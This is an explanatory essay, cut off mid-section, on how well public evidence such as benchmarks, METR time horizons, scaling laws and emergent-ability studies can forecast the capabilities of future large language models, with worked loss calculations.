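# How Far Public Evidence Can Predict the Future Abilities of Large Language Models

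## What is being predicted, and what outsiders can see

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of examples to continue text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers and outside researchers measure a model by setting it problems and counting how many it solves. The count describes one model, on one set of problems, at the time of the test. People usually want to know how the model will do on work that nobody has tested, or what next year's model will be able to do, but neither answer follows from the count. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of scientists, how models acquire new capabilities is often "difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).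 The same passage uses "evaluation gap" for the difference between benchmark results and usefulness or risk in the real world.

### How developers make and measure a model

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4, from 2023, about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens of text and code. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The model learns what it does about grammar, arithmetic and programming because this helps it predict the next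 token. The result of pretraining is called a base model. A model's training distribution is the range of text, code and tasks it was trained on, with their relative frequencies.

Developers check how well the model predicts by testing it on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff explaining that if the held-out text is too similar to the training text, a change that only makes the model memorise better will seem to make it smarter. They therefore tested on OpenAI's internal codebase, which they know is not on the public internet.

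Pretraining loss is the model's average error on held-out text. For each token, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then averages. Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three successive positions:

−ln 0.5 = 0.69, −ln 0.25 = 1.39, −ln 0.8 = 0.22  
loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. More than half of the loss here comes from the second token, to which the model gave a low probability. Researchers also call loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, about 2.2 here, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits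 it into tokens (longer tokens are harder to predict), so different companies' losses can't be compared directly.

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model afterwards. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards successful outputs, such as a program that passes its tests. Gains in ability increasingly come from this stage, as heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its summary of the international report. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. More compute allows a larger model, more training text or longer reasoning before each answer.

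A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of one of the best known, MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering history, genetics, law and many other subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when random guessing would have earned 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no room left for improvement. A benchmark is called saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes forecasting difficult. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's models, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

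Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It makes a test of ability partly a test of memory. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison between GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a fresh set of the same kind. Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k.

Two measures are meant to stay useful for longer than any single benchmark. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI maintains it, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI. The second is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

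### Two kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolation to new inputs concerns how an existing model performs on problems unlike those in its training distribution. To test this, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to counting inversions in a list. They asked five models to solve them in Python, in JavaScript and in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which act on a strip of memory cells. Each problem required the same algorithm in every language, so only the notation changed. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, even with full documentation in the prompt, and in one language no model solved any problems.

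A second experiment makes it harder to read this result as a plain failure to extrapolate. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4, which had managed 11.2% at best in the first study, now averaged 99.7% across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. On Brainfuck, both models often relied on a more familiar language, writing and debugging Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, the number of problems solved out of 80 fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. The second result is the better guide to what a model will do in practice, since people increasingly use models with tools, though the first tells us more about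 what a model can do unaided. A claim about how well a model extrapolates to new inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools the model had.

Extrapolation to new scale means predicting the abilities of a model that developers have yet to build, with more compute, more data or better methods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2026 Lee extended roughly that trend and projected that models would complete week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*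 (Faisal, 2026), the update put the horizon of recent models at about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the old and new figures do not come from quite the same test. Still, the horizon had grown as Lee projected, but faster, and the gap showed within a few months.

Succeeding at one kind of extrapolation does not mean succeeding at the other. The six coding agents that Sharma and colleagues tested score within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public Python projects. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scores 78.2%. On the esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, about 88 points behind GPT-5.4. A forecaster who had predicted the 2026 SWE-Bench scores exactly, years ahead, would have extrapolated to new scale about as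 well as anyone could, but would have had no reason to expect that difference. A high position on the ECI does not guarantee good performance on real work either. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that top the index.

The inference fails in the other direction too. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score in strange languages is one model's result, so it can't establish a trend. The score is also so close to the maximum that the same test could hardly measure how much better a successor was, let alone indicate when one will manage a month-long project.

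Most forecasts that matter to people need both kinds at once. For example, predicting whether a model in 2028 can do a month of ordinary office work means predicting how a future model will perform on tasks unlike those used to measure the trend. METR's tasks are mainly self-contained, automatically scored problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

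### What an outsider can observe

Here, an outsider is anyone without access to a developer's internal records, including nearly all academics, journalists and officials, as well as rival companies. Outsiders can question released models, run their own tests, and read the scores and papers that developers publish. They can also download open-weight models, whose weights are public. This is the most useful kind of access for research, because anyone with enough hardware can compute such a model's loss on any text, train it further or repeat someone else's experiment. However, the weights do not come with a list of what the model was trained on unless the developer supplies one.

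Even the public record is incomplete. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some releases. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's training data. This makes it much harder to predict how the model will handle new inputs, because whether a problem is new to a model depends on what it was trained on. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the training data of the models they tested, so they counted public code repositories on GitHub. They found 684,596 tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like play scripts. The count is a sensible substitute, but it cannot rule out that a company privately generated its own training material. Sharma and Chopra argue that no company would have a commercial reason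 to do so.

Outsiders usually cannot see how much compute went into a model or how many training runs failed. A trend line through released models includes only the attempts that a company thought worth releasing, so it may look smoother than the work behind it. It also leaves out internal models, which a developer has trained and may be using but has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026 and had still not released them in early November. According to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a mathematician at the company proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a Claude model that was still internal, so the public learned of this ability before it could use or test the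 model.

A few outsiders see more than the public does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. Such access requires the companies' consent, and everyone else has to trust the evaluator about anything it cannot publish.

### Three kinds of ignorance

When somebody says that "we don't know" what the next models will do, the phrase can cover three quite different situations.

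Some of the relevant facts are not yet known to anyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities as the company's pretraining loss falls, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also does not know the lowest loss that any model could reach, since some of the unpredictability in text is permanent. He has access to OpenAI's internal data, so disclosing more of it would not settle these questions. Settling them will require building the models or finding a better theory.

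Other facts are known only to developers: what a model trained on, how many runs failed, and how the internal models score. These facts can matter a good deal, and disclosing them would help outsiders immediately. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone leave room for the claim that its pace of progress has not changed, apart from one jump, but that the scores of its internal models, which METR included in a heavily redacted report, leave no room for it.

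Published facts can also support several readings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, New Scientist took its modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, and GPT-4 with much older technology. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Neither side had secret information. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks such disputes can't be resolved at present, because no scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This is a strong objection to claims about how much models have improved, but a weaker one to a forecast that a model will finish a particular kind of task by a particular date, which needs no such scale.

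A question can change from one kind to another when secret information becomes public. OpenAI's loss figures were a trade secret until November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi records that after their release, readers disagreed over whether the shape of the curve was real or an artefact of measurement.

People who study these models hold three main views of how predictable they are. The first is that capability grows along measurable curves, so loss, compute and trends in test scores support useful forecasts of models not yet built. The second is that specific abilities appear without warning, even while the loss falls smoothly. The third is that models improve mainly in the areas their training data covers, so forecasts are limited by how much the forecaster knows about what developers will train them on next.

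## The view that capability growth follows measurable curves

Forecasting a future model requires a quantity that changes in a regular way as models grow. Pretraining loss is the best candidate so far. It falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the model's weights), training text and compute. In good conditions, a curve fitted to small models predicts the loss of a much larger one to within about one percent. People who hold the first view think this is enough to forecast abilities, because if loss is predictable and task scores follow it closely, one can estimate what a model will do before it is trained.

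### Scaling laws for loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute used, as long as the other two were plentiful. This means, for example, that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 whatever the model's size, and that the results lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ten times more compute, used efficiently, lowered the loss by about 11%.

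Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. A forecaster who knows roughly how big a model is and how much text it was trained on can therefore ignore most of its design. They also measured loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. This loss was higher than the loss on the kind of text used for training by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together.

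A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling either one doubles the compute required. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, where C is compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to contradict their own exponents, in which extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. Developers still followed it, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on 300 billion tokens each.

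The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. This sets how much each adjustment changes the weights, and developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of one length for every model and estimated the loss of short runs from the middle of long ones, when the learning rate was still too high. That made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the trade-off between size and data. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

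To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU by more than 7 percentage points with a quarter of the parameters. Loss again fell smoothly in a larger and better experiment, which is good evidence for the first view. But for two years developers had built models far too large for their compute budgets because they followed the best published curve.

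### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because no predictor can always guess the next word a person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly these extra losses shrink, and A and B set their scale. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to their training runs rather than deriving them from theory: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

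For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data:

A/N^α = 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083  
B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163  
L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times more of both, 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens:

A/N^α = 0.038  
B/D^β = 0.086  
L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The larger model takes a hundred times more compute, and its loss is lower by about 0.12. That is about half of the 0.25 that scale could remove, since the rest of the original 1.94 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Perplexity falls from about 6.9 to about 6.1, which is equivalent to reducing the number of equally likely next tokens by the same amount.

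In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. A programming choice had also made the original fitting procedure stop too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the two models above have losses of about 1.97 and 1.89.

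The correction also removed an inconsistency. The original fit implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues used and what their two other methods recommended. This agreement is reassuring, but the error was in one of the field's most widely used formulas, and it went unnoticed for two years until an outside group found it by working from the colours in a chart.

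### GPT-4's forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI made the forecast because a company can afford to try many settings on a small model but not on its largest, so it needs to know beforehand that the large run will work.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which was held out of the training data. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute C grows, and c, like E, is a floor on the loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from it, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

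OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions, using a benchmark called HumanEval and models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that pass the tests) rather than the ordinary score. On an ordinary scale, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one that never solves it. The logarithm makes a rise from 0.1% to 1% as visible as a rise from 10% to 100%, so a trend can show up long before the model is useful.

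This works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI suspected that the same law holds for every problem in the benchmark, but could not check this for the hardest ones. It also wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict, citing a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

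Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance. OpenAI's charts give the smaller models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's, and the company withheld the actual compute, the model's size and its training data. It also chose which predictions to publish. Still, OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, and correctly predicting the performance of a model trained with at least a thousand times more compute is much harder than fitting a curve to models that already have scores.

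### From loss to scores on tasks

Other groups have since publicly tried to forecast ordinary benchmark scores. They usually predict a model's loss from its planned size and training data, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve fitted to existing models.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested this on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They focused on over-training, which means training a small model on far more text than the optimal amount under Hoffmann's rule. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to run. From experiments that used 1/300 of the compute, they predicted the loss of one over-trained model with an error of 0.7%. That model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the optimal amount.

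For the second step they used this curve:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and ε, k and γ are constants to fit. With 1/20 of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks with a relative error of 0.05%. For the over-trained model, the relative error was 3.6%. Predictions for individual tasks could be much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, predictions of the larger model's error rate were off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training data. Overestimates on some tasks presumably cancelled underestimates on others. The method can therefore be useful for predicting a model's general level but of little use for predicting a particular skill.

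One remedy is to use a separate loss for each task. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much probability a model gives to a benchmark's correct answers, and used that in place of its loss on general text. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the same architecture and data mix as two target models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two targets. They fitted a sigmoid to predict accuracy from task loss. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near chance, rises steeply and levels off near the maximum. The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy.

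| Benchmark | Number of questions | Error for the 7B model | Error for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is about 4 points. The 11-point error on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is too large for most purposes, while the MMLU forecasts are very accurate. One warning sign that Bhagia and colleagues found can be checked in advance: if a small model's loss on a task fluctuated between successive saved versions, the forecast for the large model tended to be poor.

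They also tried loss on general web text as the intermediate step. This cut the error on ARC-Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points but raised it on MMLU and HellaSwag. It is hard to know which loss will work best for a task until the large model has a score. They then used the same ladder to predict the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters, using 0.45% of that model's compute. The error stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, and the tasks that had been hard to predict before were hard again.

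Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is difficult to predict partly because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). A model scores a point only if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. Scale may raise the correct option's probability smoothly, but the model can still miss the point if scale also raises the probability of one wrong option. A forecaster therefore has to predict both. When Bhagia and colleagues included the wrong answers in their intermediate loss, the second step, predicting accuracy from that loss, became more accurate on average. But the new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it produced large errors in predicted accuracy, and the overall error on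 MMLU rose to 9 or 10 points.

### Using other developers' models

Training a ladder costs money, and each ladder covers only one recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids training by using about 100 existing public models. Its main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in different sizes.

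Ruan and colleagues began with models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Finally, they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to predict performance on harder tasks from the three combinations.

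"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, which earlier researchers had described as emergent. The typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when the same scores were predicted from compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions matched the new results well. This is stronger evidence than the original fit, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit models that had not been released.

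The same method worked for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's and Claude 2's overall scores on a collection of agent tasks to within about 2 points. But the method predicts a model's agent score from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which they already had. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, one would also have to predict its ordinary scores, which requires knowing how efficiently its developer turns compute into capability. The result does show that skill at agent tasks in 2024 was predictable from other abilities, because models that were better at programming and general knowledge were also better at agent tasks.

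### Prediction methods from 2026

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the benchmark scores a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget after good post-training. They used scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that 98% of models fall below at any given level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than twice Chinchilla's budget, the curves are at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems of a competition mathematics set and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

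Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. However, only 2% of models should lie above the curve, so an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many do. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On mathematics, the curve kept moving up as developers found ways to get better results from the same pretraining compute. The researchers also compared models only within the range of compute that the earlier period covered, so their test shows that the curves last for a few months, but not whether they hold for larger compute budgets.

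Other researchers use neural networks instead of simple formulas. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, to forecast the progress of training runs. It takes the scores from the first 20% of a run, together with the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Averaging these probabilities into a single loss discards information, since two models can have the same average but be good at predicting different tokens. Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu was off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid curves, even though the sigmoids were given the true future loss. NeuNeu was trained on data from models of up to 1 billion parameters and still worked on models of up to 12 billion. It also estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well, since ranges that should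 have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

NeuNeu can't make predictions until a training run is a fifth complete, so it extrapolates by a factor of five in compute, within a single run. A developer could use it to decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not to predict the abilities of a model planned for next year.

The third method is meant for tasks that are too hard for small models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave each model a solution written by an expert and recorded how well the model predicted each token. A model that fails to solve an olympiad problem may still give a high probability to the key step when given the earlier steps. The researchers computed statistics such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top guesses, and gave more weight to rare or uncertain tokens.

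Patel and colleagues used these measures to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. For training runs in progress, they used the measures to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of the alternatives. They are sceptical of older methods, and cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues which found that only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably. Patel and colleagues' results make it likely that a forecaster with good measurements could do better, though an 18-fold increase is small compared with the 10,000-fold gap that OpenAI reported for loss.

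### What every fit assumes

All these methods treat the new model as a larger version of the old ones. They work only if the new model has the same training recipe and mix of training data, and if the curve keeps its shape outside the range of the experiments.

When the training data changes, the general form of the curve holds up better than its details. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and in both cases the best split between model size and data was close to even. But when Gadre and colleagues trained models on filtered English web text and tried to predict their loss on code, the predictions were often badly off. Oddly, predictions for German text were reliable. A company that adds a lot of code or mathematics to its next training set therefore changes something the old curve depends on, usually without outsiders knowing.

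Changes in the training recipe have caused larger errors. When Hu and colleagues tested ordinary sigmoid curves on models with different data, sizes and architectures, the error was around four times higher than on repeats of the original runs. The model families that Ruan and colleagues compared also gain very different amounts from added compute. Ten times more compute raised the main capability measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. A curve fitted to OPT would have predicted only a quarter of Llama 2's gain. Post-training further complicates forecasts because the formulas for loss leave it out. Zhang and colleagues include it, but they accept that a really new recipe would push models above their curves, and a forecaster would discover this only after the models appeared.

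Forecasts also get worse quickly as the gap between the fitted models and the target model grows. Gadre and colleagues' near-perfect prediction for 17 tasks relied on including a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit. Without that model, the relative error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score with a relative error of 1.3% when their ladder of smaller models used 3.2% of its compute, and about 12% when the ladder used 0.1%. A company can reduce the error by training a somewhat larger test model, but an outsider who wants to forecast a model far beyond anything public cannot.

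The shape of the curve is the hardest assumption to defend because no accepted theory explains it. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, so fits to the smallest models gave different projections from fits to larger ones. For accuracy, the shape can depend on how the question is asked. Bhagia and colleagues got smooth curves when they scored each possible answer separately. When they listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter, as most tests do, small models did no better than chance, and the accuracy of large models jumped at a certain point during training. No sigmoid fitted the whole course of training. They could predict the final score only with data from the large models' own training, and in one case they needed data up to the halfway point.

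A curve of the right shape can still give wrong predictions if its floor, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, is wrong. The two sets of constants for Hoffmann's formula give losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 0.04. The difference grows to 0.07 with a hundred times more compute and to 0.13 with unlimited compute. That last difference is slightly more than the whole improvement that Hoffmann's constants give for the hundredfold increase.

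## The view that new abilities arrive without warning

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that large models have predictable loss on a broad range of text but unpredictable specific abilities. The researchers worked at Anthropic and accepted scaling laws. Five of them, including Jared Kaplan, had worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws for loss. They thought that predictable loss made the surprises more serious, because a company will pay for a larger model if it is confident the model will be better overall, and may find out only afterwards what the model can do.

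The clearest example given for this view is arithmetic. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write short programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of their programs that worked then rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled.

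Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a language model's performance to predicting the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on one day. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on those tokens. If a larger model adds perfectly, its loss on them falls to zero, but its average loss over all text falls by only 0.0000023. Even an excellent forecast of the average can easily be off by 0.02, thousands of times that amount. An accurate forecast of loss could therefore give no sign of the new skill.

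### Emergent abilities and their thresholds

Researchers usually call abilities that arrive without warning emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Most of the paper's examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem. On these tasks, models do no better than chance up to a certain size, and then do much better. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases from earlier papers and listed the smallest model that had shown each ability.

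| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
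| Answering truthfully on TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 30,000 in compute, and it is hard to see how anyone could have guessed their order beforehand. The last row shows how misleading a lack of improvement can be. Even at their largest sizes, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on this test, Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance without such a change, using the same general kind of model as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

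Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. A developer who had tried either technique on small models might reasonably have given up on it. But another group soon got instruction-following to work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended on the method as well as size.

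Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed, and that better training data could lower it. Some of the suddenness also comes from having so few models to compare. GPT-3 has no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether skill at addition really jumped or climbed steeply but steadily. Still, a forecaster in 2020 had only the existing versions to work with.

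### When larger models do worse

Forecasts sometimes get even the direction of a trend wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11, after checking the results on private models that the contestants could not have used to choose their examples.

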